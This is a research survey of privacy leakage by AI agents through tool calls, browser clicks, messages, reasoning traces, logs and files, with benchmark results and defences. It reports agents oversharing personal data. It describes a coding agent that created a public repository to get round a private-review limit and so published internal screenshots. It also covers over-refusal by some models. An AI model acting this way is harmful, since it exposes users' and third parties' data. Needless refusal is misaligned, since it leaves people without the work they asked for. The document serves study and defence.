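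Shabista and colleagues also analysed tool calls from a prototype smart-home agent. In preliminary tests, most of the calls disclosed personal or sensitive details in their arguments alone. The summary of their five-minute talk gives no figures, so it is better evidence of how this disclosure happens than of how often it does.

Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. With an ordinary system prompt, 81 to 88 percent of the tool calls included at least one piece of personal data the tool did not need. For example, all three models put couples counselling and the counsellor's name in the title of a calendar event, when "Appointment" would have been enough.

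Those models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Fu and Fu tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The models completed 93 to 100 percent of the 60 everyday tasks, with unauthorised disclosure rates of 77 to 88 percent. The tasks put unneeded personal data next to optional fields, so rates in ordinary use may be lower. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

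Some agents also send requests they turn out not to need, because the harness tries to save time by guessing which calls the model will want next and making them early. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a user asks about the penalty for breaking a lease. The agent uses the results of a search on tenancy law but discards those of two other early searches, for apartments and personal loan rates. The companies that answered the discarded searches may still keep a record of them. Someone reading those records could infer that the user faces eviction and needs a loan, which the user never said.

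To measure the effect, the researchers asked a model to pick from a list the sensitive topic behind each of 30 tasks. When the agent followed a fixed plan, the model was right 44 percent of the time if it saw only the calls the agent needed, and 97 percent if it also saw the speculative ones. When a real model chose the agent's calls, accuracy with the speculative calls included was 49 percent, compared with the 3 percent expected from guessing.

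### Clicks as well as text

*SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use websites through a browser. Such an agent makes a tool call each time it types, clicks or scrolls, and the website can record these actions. The paper defines oversharing as an agent revealing information the task does not need, with no attacker involved. It classifies oversharing by channel (content or behaviour) and by directness (explicit or implicit).

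Their main example is a user who wants affordable glucose test strips and whose messages also mention a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce in four ways:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" | Types "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Behaviour | Clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers |

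The researchers invented shoppers and sorted each one's details by hand into those the task needed and those it did not. They presented the details as a chat, a forwarded email or a direct request. Each of these three styles had 30 shoppers on each of two live sites, Amazon and eBay, which made 180 tasks. They ran every task with each combination of two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs. Browser-Use works in small steps, such as single clicks, while AutoGen does more in each step. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every step.

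Agents overshared in every combination. The table shows explicit oversharing, with behavioural events first and content events second:

| Framework and site | GPT-4o | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, Amazon | 905 / 182 | 302 / 181 | 674 / 382 |
| Browser-Use, eBay | 28 / 58 | 168 / 31 | 220 / 12 |
| AutoGen, Amazon | 223 / 4 | 78 / 17 | 198 / 16 |
| AutoGen, eBay | 342 / 46 | 81 / 8 | 87 / 12 |

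The paper's main result, that behavioural oversharing is five times as common as content oversharing, comes from the first cell. The twelve cells together contain 3,306 behavioural events and 949 content events, a ratio of about 3.5. Content events were more common in one cell, GPT-4o with Browser-Use on eBay.

Unlike explicit oversharing, implicit oversharing occurs more often through content than through behaviour. Roh and colleagues report it only for Browser-Use, counting 487 content events and 132 behavioural ones. When both kinds of oversharing are combined, behavioural events in Browser-Use still outnumber content events by about 1.8 to 1, so a study that looked only at typed text would miss more than half of the events.

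The counts also depend on how many actions an agent takes. With GPT-4o on Amazon, Browser-Use produced four times as many explicit behavioural events as AutoGen, but AutoGen produced nearly twice as many per action (0.61 against 0.33). Both figures measure events rather than facts revealed, so an agent that clicks on three Bluetooth products adds three events even though it discloses only one preference.

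Many of the disclosures were also mild. In one prompt, the shopper says they want test strips with Bluetooth that sync with an iPhone, then asks for strips that fit standard meters. The researchers class the Bluetooth preference as irrelevant, so a search that includes it counts as oversharing, although a helpful human assistant might well search for it too. They found that the models mostly left health information out of their search queries and overshared lifestyle preferences.

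The judge's assessments are somewhat uncertain because it received the agent's memory and next goal along with each action, while Amazon sees only the action. The judge could therefore flag a click as revealing because it knew the reason for the click, even if Amazon would have learned little from it.

When Roh and colleagues told the agent not to use irrelevant information, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9 to 86.0 percent. They suggest that mentioning irrelevant information may draw the model's attention to it. The test covered only 13 shoppers, with one model, one framework and one site, so the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on such instructions, but it isn't a reliable estimate of their effect.

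Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked better. Task success rose most in chat-style tasks on Amazon with Browser-Use, by 17.9 percentage points to 100 percent, or about five more tasks. In the other five Browser-Use settings, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 10.7, and AutoGen improved noticeably in only one of six. Browser-Use agents also reported their own success, and a request with fewer preferences is easier to satisfy. The results are good evidence that agents can shop without the extra data, but weaker evidence that removing it improves their performance.

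The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and shopping sites have unusually many filters and recommendations. The team also tried ten prompts on three commercial browser agents. Brave's AI browsing and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas shared no irrelevant information. Perplexity's Comet pasted an entire forwarded email, including a history of abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. Three of the four researchers worked or interned at Brave, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

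### What a series of calls reveals

Observers can also infer private information by combining calls. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researches questions using both a company's private documents and the web. The agent searches the web twice for the online traffic growth of a shop called Lee's Market in 2020, then finds the answer in a private document. Its third search, for the next question, includes the figure of 15 percent. Anyone who sees all three searches can guess that the shop's traffic grew by 15 percent.

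The researchers built 1,001 chains of linked questions like this and gave another model, the observer, only the agent's web searches. When the agent was a small model, Qwen3-4B, the observer worked out at least part of a private fact in 34.0 percent of chains. Training the agent to answer more questions correctly raised this share to 51.8 percent, partly because the agent then searched more.

Calls can also reveal what kind of person the user is. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, invented 1,000 people, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship, religion and phone number. Agents carried out one task for each person in travel, health, shopping and career learning, using real MCP tools. A model then guessed the attributes from the record of calls:

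| What the model received | Attributes guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| No calls | 17.97 |
| Calls to one server | 24.24 |
| All calls in one task | 26.25 |
| All calls in the person's four tasks | 32.77 |

The tool-call arguments revealed the most. The model scored 27.71 percent when it saw the arguments without the results, slightly better than with the complete record. It scored 14.53 percent, worse than guessing, when it saw only the tool names and the order of calls. The model rarely identified people, with 35 correct answers out of 16,000 for names, contact details and ID numbers. It did much better on citizenship (57.73 percent) and religion (50.03 percent).

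A gain of eight points over guessing is modest for one task. A real service might see a customer's calls for years, which would improve its inferences. But the researchers used each profile to write the tasks and simulate the user, so the calls may reflect the person more closely than real ones would. *IntentMiner* (2025) describes a related attack in which a hostile MCP server infers the purpose of each call and combines these inferences to identify the user's goal.

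An observer can infer something about a user's question without seeing the arguments of the agent's tool calls. An internet provider can usually see which sites an agent contacts, though not which pages it reads or what it searches for. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for a single question. They had a model reconstruct the question from the list of domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the question's purpose and 0.74 for needing the same type of source, but only 0.52 for matching its meaning. An observer would therefore typically learn what sort of question the user asked, but not all the details. The "over 73%" recovery reported in the abstract refers to scores like these, not to the share of questions recovered.

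Over seven sessions, the attack also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but simply guessing that everyone was insured and had never served might also score well. The attack works only if domain names are visible and the user is not using a VPN, a service that hides which sites a computer contacts.

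*PersonaFingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result with encrypted traffic. Agents browsed several sites while acting as one of 15 types of person, and software identified the type with about 84 percent accuracy.

Mohammadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that an observer on the network did no better than chance. This is probably because their agents used a handful of general services. A research agent contacts dozens of specialised sites, and a visit to a fertility clinic's site reveals more than a visit to a search engine.

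### Ways to narrow the channel

*Coarser arguments* give the service only the precision it needs. Li and Xu's program, which sits between the agent and its tools, deletes optional fields, replaces street addresses with cities, rounds coordinates, and substitutes placeholders for personal details. On 307 calls from three models, it cut their privacy exposure score by 81 to 92 percent, and all the rewritten arguments remained valid. Valid arguments can still produce a worse answer, however. A city is precise enough for a forecast but not for walking directions, and the rewriting failed in 4 of 20 map cases. The program must also recognise personal data before it can remove it, and its standard version caught only 43 percent of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. Shabista and colleagues run a similar program on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so this approach does not need powerful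 hardware.

*Local processing* avoids the request. For example, a phone could download the forecasts for a whole region and look up the doctor's neighbourhood itself. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this idea on speculative calls. Without protection, the observing model identified the sensitive topic 49 percent of the time. Handling the calls with a local substitute reduced this to zero, and rewriting sensitive arguments in general terms reduced it to 4 percent. Removing personal identifiers reduced it only to 47 percent, because a search about eviction is revealing even when it names nobody. In a separate test, none of the methods clearly reduced task success, but a local substitute is only useful if its data is good enough.

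When a model runs locally, its tools can still contact outside services. Jeong and colleagues note that running the model locally also makes the agent's browsing visible to the user's internet provider, whereas a hosted agent browses from the company's servers.

*Using fewer services* reduces the number of recipients. When Jeong and colleagues kept only a tenth of the domains, the score for recovering the question's purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61, and the rated quality of the agent's reports hardly changed. Adding five decoy questions to each real one reduced the score to 0.57 but created much more traffic. But a user who sends everything to one company lets that company link the calls, and linking made Duan and colleagues' attack more successful. Using fewer services therefore protects better against someone watching the network than against the services themselves.

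*Checks on outgoing arguments* determine which values a tool call may send. Before the harness sends a call, Fu and Fu's system, ArguShield, checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this service should receive it. It then sends the value, asks the user or removes it. In the clinic booking, it should send the name and time, ask the user about a phone number and remove the note about depression.

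Fu and Fu compared this with simply adding a privacy instruction. Each cell gives the rate of unauthorised disclosure, then the share of tasks completed, on the everyday tasks:

| Model | No protection (%) | Privacy instruction (%) | ArguShield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77 / 98 | 0 / 55 | 5 / 98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 88 / 97 | 7 / 75 | 15 / 97 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 83 / 93 | 5 / 82 | 12 / 93 |
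| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87 / 100 | 2 / 87 | 3 / 100 |

The instruction nearly eliminated unauthorised disclosure, but the agents also withheld data the tasks needed. In Li and Xu's test, 36 percent of GPT-4o's calls and 76 percent of Llama's still contained unneeded data despite a privacy instruction with examples. These results and the increase that Roh and colleagues saw suggest that an instruction's effect depends heavily on the model and the wording, and that tests of it should also measure task success.

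ArguShield's completion rates assume that the user approves every request. If the user refused them all, agents would still complete 93 percent of tasks, so most of the data in those requests is not essential. ArguShield protects medical, financial and similar data better than low-risk details such as preferences and schedules, which an observer can combine into a profile. On everyday tasks, it let through 55 percent of the low-risk details it should have stopped, but only 2 percent of the more sensitive ones.

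Training can directly target leaks from combinations of calls. Gurung and colleagues penalised their agent for searches that were revealing alone or together with earlier ones. Leakage fell from 34.0 to 6.5 percent of chains, and the share of chains the agent answered correctly rose from 48.7 to 58.1 percent. The agent searched more after training, making 5.1 web searches per chain instead of 3.8, but it named the company in 17 percent of them instead of 43 percent. In a smaller test, a stronger observing model, Claude Opus 4.7, still found leaks in 14.3 percent of chains.

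None of these controls handles clicks well. When an agent clicks on a filter on a web page, its tool call may contain only the item's number, such as "click 14". A program that scans text for personal details would not flag "14", but the browser then loads the page for "Recently Divorced", which reveals the agent's choice to the website. To catch this, a control has to look up the label and destination of item 14 before the click. Scrolling is harder still because it may involve no label, so the control would have to judge what the whole sequence of actions suggests.

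Fu and Fu partly did this by converting browser actions into structured arguments that ArguShield could check. On 123 tasks from the AgentDAM benchmark, the disclosure rate fell from 75 to 13 percent. But according to Roh and colleagues, AgentDAM measures only disclosures in text, so the result is little evidence that ArguShield prevents disclosures through clicks. Removing the mention of the divorce from the request before the agent starts protects against disclosure through both text and clicks.

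## Writing: replies, messages, files and logs

After changing the booking, the clinic's assistant confirms the change to the staff member and emails the physiotherapist. It may also save a note, and the harness records the whole job in a log. These outputs have different readers and last for different lengths of time.

| Output | Who can observe it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | The user | As long as the conversation history |
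| Email or chat to named people | The addressees, and anyone they forward it to | Until every recipient deletes it |
| Public post or code repository | Anyone | Indefinitely, because strangers can copy it |
| File | Anyone who can open the folder, now or later | Until somebody deletes it and its backups |
| Message to another agent | That agent's operator and model provider | One task, or longer if the agent saves it |
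| Log or reasoning trace | Administrators, and any supplier with access to the records | Until the retention period ends, if there is one |

With a hosted model, the provider can observe all of these too.

Suppose the assistant writes, "The patient, who has a history of depression, now has an appointment on Thursday at ten." This exposes nothing in a reply to a staff member who can already open the record. The mention of depression is over-exposure in the email to the physiotherapist, and a leak in a chat channel that the clinic's accountant and cleaners also read. In a log, it may do no harm until the clinic sends the log to a software supplier to investigate a fault, perhaps a year later.

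### The reply to the user

Researchers have checked the reply more than any other output because it is easy to capture and the earlier tests were for chatbots, which produce little else. The reply is also often the least risky output, because the user either supplied the data or has permission to see it.

This changes when the user is a customer or patient and the agent holds other people's records. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) simulated services such as a hospital's patient portal. The model's instructions contained three invented people's records and a rule against telling the logged-in user about the other two. When the user asked directly for another patient's social security number and diagnosis, the smaller version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, disclosed something in 26 percent of cases. When the user supplied a wrong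 detail and asked the model to correct it, the rate rose to 96 percent. In one reply, the model wrote that it could not confirm or correct the number, then gave the right one. Google's Gemma 4 models almost never disclosed anything when asked for a correction.

Some replies revealed a fact without stating it. When Qwen3 32B reasoned before answering whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, it refused to say in 75 percent of cases where the person had one and 25 percent where they did not. A refusal therefore triples the odds that the person has a diagnosis. A filter that looks for names and numbers would miss this. The portal could avoid the problem by loading only the logged-in patient's record.

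### What agents send to other people

*AgentPrivArena* tests agents that write to people other than the user. It adapts 389 tasks from the older benchmark PrivacyLens so that the agent has to find the records itself. The agent searches a wiki, two chat services, email, a social network and a calendar, all real software that the researchers ran on their own machines and filled with invented data.

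The agent has 28 tools of three kinds. Thirteen *discovery* tools locate records, eight *access* tools return their contents, and seven *write* tools send or change something. Some of the search tools also return message text, so the first two kinds overlap.

The researchers tested five models with no protection. Of the 1,175 protected items in the tasks, 79.2 percent reached the agent's context. In 46.8 percent of tasks, the agent's final action disclosed at least one protected item, according to at least two of three AI judges.

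The first figure is a share of items and the second is a share of tasks, so subtracting one from the other does not show that agents held back about a third of what they read. For example, an agent might have two tasks, one with four protected items and one with a single item. It reads all four items in the first task and mentions one of them in an email, but never finds the item in the second. It has acquired 80 percent of the items and leaked in 50 percent of the tasks, but it has disclosed only 20 percent of the items.

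### Checking a message before it goes out

The same researchers built an audit that runs alongside the agent. After each batch of reads, a second model lists the facts the agent has seen, with the five parameters of contextual integrity for each. It may send the agent a short advisory note, but it does not withhold any records. When the agent tries to send or post something, the second model compares the draft with the list and lets each fact through, replaces it with something more general, or blocks it.

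The researchers ran the audit with three different criteria:

- *Personal information*: does this fact disclose identifying information about someone other than the user?
- *Necessity*: does the task need this fact?
- *Contextual integrity*: is it appropriate to share this fact about this person with this recipient, by this route, for this purpose?

They compared these with a system prompt that told the agent to be careful about privacy but gave no rule for deciding. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a leak.

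| Model | No protection | Privacy prompt | Audit: personal information | Audit: necessity | Audit: contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 20.5 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8 | 53.9 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.8 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 40.3 | 37.6 | 23.5 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
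| Average | 46.8 | 43.0 | 26.5 | 19.7 | 17.8 |

Average helpfulness, which the judges scored from 0 to 3, hardly changed. It was 2.60 without protection, 2.64 with the prompt, and between 2.55 and 2.59 with the audits. The audits roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

The audit reduced leakage far more than the wording of the rule did. Leakage averaged 40.7 percent when the researchers put the same three criteria in the agent's instructions instead. They cannot say which part of the audit reduced leakage, because it combines a structured list, a second model and the power to stop a message. Under the contextual-integrity audit, 74.2 percent of protected items still reached the context, so the audit does not work by making the agent read less.

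The necessity and contextual integrity criteria performed almost equally well, and the small gap between them may come from the test. Its list of protected items comes from PrivacyLens, which is based on contextual integrity, so contextual integrity had an advantage.

An audit based on contextual integrity can catch disclosures as small as a form of address. In one case, a user's father greets her in a chat channel that her colleagues also read. The agent drafts a reply that leaves out the confidential legal notes it has seen, but the audit rejects the draft because it begins with "Dad", which would reveal to her colleagues that they are related. The final message begins "Good morning, Charles!" The judges gave this full marks, though many users would find it strange to greet their father by his first name.

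In another case, closer to the clinic's, a colleague asks in a public team channel when a patient's appointment is. The audit first clears the appointment time for sharing, then rejects two drafts because other people can read the channel. The agent then refuses to give any details there and asks the colleague to use a private route, which protects the patient but scores zero for helpfulness. Zero scores were no more common with the audit (11.1 percent of actions) than without protection (12.4 percent).

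Some of the remaining leaks come from the first stage, where the second model failed to list 29.5 percent of the protected items the agent had read and so could not check for them later. All of the leak rates depend on AI judges, whose verdicts nobody has compared with human ones. The judges agreed least under the contextual-integrity audit, which has the best result.

### Dense workplace data

A single workplace search can return a whole meeting transcript, in which the figure the agent needs is next to a remark about somebody's redundancy. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 125 simulated workplace tasks. Each task normally involves four pieces of information the recipient needs and four they should not get. A language model simulated the office software and mixed the sensitive pieces with ordinary content.

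The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed any sensitive piece of information. The leakage rate is the average share of sensitive pieces disclosed, and the conveyance rate is the average share of needed pieces that reached the recipient. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 27.8 percent, a leakage rate of 11.2 percent and a conveyance rate of 93.0 percent, so its messages look more than twice as leaky when measured by tasks rather than by pieces.

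Violation rates for the nine models ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3, which also had the highest leakage rate, at 26.7 percent. DeepSeek-R1's low violation rate is not very impressive, because it delivered only 53 percent of what recipients needed.

Averaged over the nine models, agents committed violations in 40 percent of messages to a superior, 21 percent of messages to junior staff and 23 percent of messages outside the organisation. The models seem to restrict what they disclose to outsiders somewhat, but they disclose too much to superiors.

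As the number of pieces of each kind of material rose from one to twelve, GPT-5 committed more violations but disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive pieces. With twelve sensitive pieces in a task, the agent has more chances to disclose one, even if it protects most of them.

Ordinary user instructions, such as asking GPT-5 to be thorough, increased its violations, and listing sources for it to use nearly doubled them. GPT-5 also delivered less of the needed information in these tests. A receptionist who tells the assistant to "include everything relevant from her file" may also be making violations more likely.

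Larger versions of GPT-4.1 delivered more of the needed information but also leaked more of what they should have withheld, and more reasoning by GPT-5 helped only slightly. Two privacy prompts reduced GPT-5's violations to 21 and 22 percent, but conveyance, its delivery of needed information, fell to 81 and 85 percent. GPT-5.2 generated much of the test material and graded the results, though its grades matched human ones in 83 to 91 percent of checks. Every task contained secrets, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an office agent leaks in ordinary work.

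### Telling restraint from refusal

As in PrivacyPeek, an agent can score well simply by refusing tasks. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, separate refusal from good judgement. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios in a simulated set of personal apps, including a calendar, a to-do list and a messenger. Each scenario specifies what the agent's message must include and what it must leave out. The scenarios test three mistakes:

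- copying private items that sit next to the relevant ones on the screen
- sending everything when a request is vague
- sending something to a person for whom it is unsuitable

In the main test, the agents received the contents of the apps as text and wrote one output. If *L* is the share of scenarios with a leak and *R* is the share the agent refused, the leak rate among the scenarios it attempted is:

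*L* / (1 − *R*)

The table gives six of the fifteen agents, with all figures in percent.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 43.6 | 62.4 | 22.2 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0 | 93.2 | 0.9 | 94.0 |
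| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 have similar overall leak rates, but they handled the tasks differently. Opus attempted nearly every task and chose what information to include, while GPT-5.4 refused two fifths of the tasks and leaked information in about a third of the rest. A clinic that switched from Opus to GPT-5.4 would have about the same number of leaks but many more unsent emails.

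Among agents that included everything required in more than 75 percent of scenarios, the leak rate ranged from 14.0 to 98.3 percent, so an agent's ability to complete a task is a poor guide to how much it leaks. The high end is partly due to the scoring, because an agent that pastes in the entire to-do list is certain to include the required items.

The absolute rates are much too high to describe everyday use, because the researchers generated scenarios with an automated search that favoured those in which other agents had completed the task and leaked data. Goel and Gurevych advise reading the results as a ranking.

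They also had two agents operate the apps on screen in 50 scenarios, with at most 20 steps each. Many runs ended before the agent sent anything. Among the runs that produced a message or other output, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These samples are small, but the problem still occurred in a working app.

In one run, a user asks Opus to check a to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining" items as a status update. Opus sends all twelve items, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. The benchmark counts four as leaks, but nothing on the list had been ticked off, so Opus followed the request literally. A human assistant in a hurry might have done the same.

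### Why prompts helped in one test and not another

Privacy prompts worked much better in AgentCIBench than in the other two benchmarks. Goel and Gurevych tried three prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one, they told the agent to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing. Leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent, and the share of outputs that included everything required rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. The other two prompts had similar effects.

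One possible explanation is that the agent in this test reads everything at once and writes immediately, so the instruction is still recent when it decides what to include. The agents in *AgentPrivArena* made about seven tool calls per task, and the instruction may have lost influence over those calls. Nobody has tested this directly. The scenarios in AgentCIBench were also selected for producing leaks, which leaves more room for improvement.

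Adding a second model does not guarantee a better result either. Goel and Gurevych tried a filter that removed sensitive material from finished drafts without any information about the task. Leakage fell from 37.7 to 10.2 percent, but the share of outputs that contained everything required also fell, from 63.3 to 22.5 percent. The audit in *AgentPrivArena* had information about the recipient and the purpose, and it preserved helpfulness. A filter that deletes every appointment time from the clinic's outgoing email would be useless, because the physiotherapist needs one.

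Messages to other agents can be harder to check because they form a conversation. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found in *Loose Lips* that leakage between two agents rose by up to three times when they exchanged six turns instead of one.

### Reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is an output like any other. An app may display it and a harness may store it, though developers often treat it as private.

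In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented user's profile and asked them whether to share a particular detail, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1 percent of reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 used them most often, in 5 percent. Between 19 and 78 percent of traces contained real private data.

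Leaks usually occurred because the model began by writing down the information it was asked about, such as the user's age. This was the cause in about three quarters of a sample of leaking traces that the researchers labelled by hand.

In three models, raising the reasoning limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens increased the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure by about 10 percentage points, but also increased the share of reasoning traces containing private data by about 12 points. Auditing only the answers would therefore have made longer reasoning look safer.

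In 5.55 percent of outputs on average, the models continued reasoning inside the answer, where the user could read it. Replacing private details in the reasoning trace before the model answered slightly reduced the private information in its answers, but it also reduced how much the models shared of what they should have shared, by 8 percentage points on average.

Green and colleagues tested only open models, mostly on single questions rather than full agent tasks. Newer open models still have the problem. Otroshi Shahreza found that protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3 to 49 percent of replies, depending on the model. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares several filters for removing such data and finds that none is best for every model.

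Whether this matters depends on who can read the reasoning trace. If the clinic's assistant reasons about the patient's depression but leaves it out of the email, the physiotherapist doesn't learn of it, but the diagnosis is still in any log that stores the reasoning. Commercial providers often hide or encrypt their models' reasoning, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to decode it from agent sessions that users had posted publicly. The reasoning contained a real sensitive item in 4.9 percent of 6,708 sessions and in 0.3 percent of individual reasoning blocks.

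### Logs and leftover files

A harness logs as much as possible so that developers can find out what went wrong. A full log can contain the patient's record, the tool calls and every draft of the email, including unsent ones. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that stored traces can accumulate indefinitely even as agents discard old context. If agents save their reasoning in shared memory as examples, other agents can retrieve any private data in it.

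Files that an agent saves for convenience can expose secrets. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a finding by the security company Lakera that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a command in a hidden project file when a developer tells it to always allow that command. Any password or access key in the command is saved too, and is published with the project unless the developer excludes the file. The developer may have approved the command weeks earlier and may not know that the file exists.

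Agents also write secrets into code. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), the security company GitGuardian found nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025. Code changes made with AI assistance contained secrets at about twice the rate of changes made by human developers alone. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people who rely on them may also be less experienced or work faster.

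### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026, several news sites reported that coding agents had published thousands of internal company screenshots. The reports were based on *PixelLeak*, research by the security company Glow, which identified more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. Developers at 343 organisations had published them (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*).

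Developers asked coding agents to change a program's appearance and show reviewers before-and-after pictures. GitHub lets people attach images to a review through a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line and could not use that feature. Some tried to help by putting the pictures in a new public repository and linking to them.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5 on a private version of the game Minesweeper. The agent had to show the images to reviewers without adding them to the project's repository. It reasoned that GitHub could not display images from a private repository in the review, so it created a public one. It had worked out that the images needed to be readable without a login, but did not treat this as a reason to stop.

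At one manufacturer, the images showed a utility company's billing records, and at a financial firm they included a withdrawal screen for a named client. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for reviews. At a software company, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing unreleased features.

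The same picture would have been harmless in the private review, where every reader worked on the product. It was also hard to find afterwards, because scanners that search text for secrets cannot read a number in a picture. In 93 percent of cases, the images were also in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the accounts that the company's security team monitors.

Glow sells security software for AI on company computers, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, cover the same research and do not confirm it independently. The lab test shows that an agent can do this unprompted, but not how many of the 13,000 images an agent posted on its own initiative and how many a developer approved.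 There is also no count of the reviews in which agents handled screenshots safely, so the figures do not give a leak rate.

Glow advises companies to search the personal accounts of everyone who contributes to their private code, including former employees. They should also check the files attached to software releases, because images there do not appear in a repository's ordinary file list.

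## How data moves from one channel to another

When the assistant emails the patient's diagnosis to the physiotherapist, the diagnosis moves through three channels. The records tool returns all ten fields, the model copies the diagnosis into an email that doesn't need it, and the email tool sends that email outside the clinic, with both tools working as designed.

The records tool is a source because it brings data to the agent, and the email tool is a sink because it lets an outsider observe data. In an agent, nearly any source can feed any sink, since whatever the source returned is still in the context when the model writes the sink's arguments. An agent with 20 sources and 10 sinks has 200 source-sink pairs, and more routes if other tools process the data in between.

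An agent's model selects which data to copy from one channel to another as it runs, and the selection may differ from one run to the next. Testers therefore have to run the agent to find out what it sends, whereas in ordinary software a reviewer can read the line of code that copies a field from one function to another.

### Over-exposed data as a formula

Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data, *O*, in a single request:

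*O* = (*S* ∖ (*N* ∪ *I*)) ∩ *R*

- *R* is everything the source returned.
- *S* is the data from the source that the sink sends to a third party.
- *I* is the data the user explicitly asked to send.
- *N* is data the user did not mention but without which the sink cannot do what the user asked.

In their example of the auditor, who should receive only a payment date and an amount, the agent emails the whole transaction record:

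- *R* = {date, amount, card number, security code}
- *I* = {date, amount}
- *N* = {}
- *S* = {date, amount, card number, security code}

Removing the date and amount from *S* leaves *O* = {card number, security code}. If the agent had sent only the date and amount, *O* would be empty, even though the card number had entered its context. The final step, ∩ *R*, keeps only data from the source, so it excludes a greeting that the model added.

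The clinic's case shows why the formula must include *N*. A staff member who says "tell the physiotherapist the new time" has not asked the assistant to send the patient's name, but the physiotherapist needs the name to change the right appointment.

The formula identifies over-exposure but can miss leakage, because it counts anything the user asks for as acceptable. If a receptionist tells the assistant to email the diagnosis, the diagnosis belongs to *I* and not to *O*, even if the clinic's rules forbid sending it.

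### How AgentRaft finds the paths

AgentRaft, the testing program by Lin and colleagues, looks for over-exposure in five stages:

1. *Map the tools.* The program draws a graph in which each point is a function the agent can call. An arrow joins two functions if the output of the first can supply the input of the second. The program compares data types to rule out impossible pairs, then has a language model check whether the remaining pairs make sense. Reading an email can lead to sending one, but it supplies nothing that a file-reading function needs.
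2. *List the paths.* It finds every route from a source to a sink that does not loop.
3. *Write test requests.* For each path, it takes an invented record and marks the fields that the user wants to send. A model then writes a natural request for those fields. Because the marking comes first, the tester knows *I* exactly.
4. *Track the data.* The program records what the source returned and what the sink sent, and a model matches fields that the agent reworded on the way.
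5. *Vote.* Three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) judge each surplus field. They consider whether leaving it out would prevent the agent from fulfilling the request, and the majority decides.

The graph makes the search much more efficient. In an office scenario with 76 known faulty paths, 150 requests based on the graph found 75 of them. Requests that a model wrote without the graph found fewer than 20 percent of the paths, even after 300 attempts.

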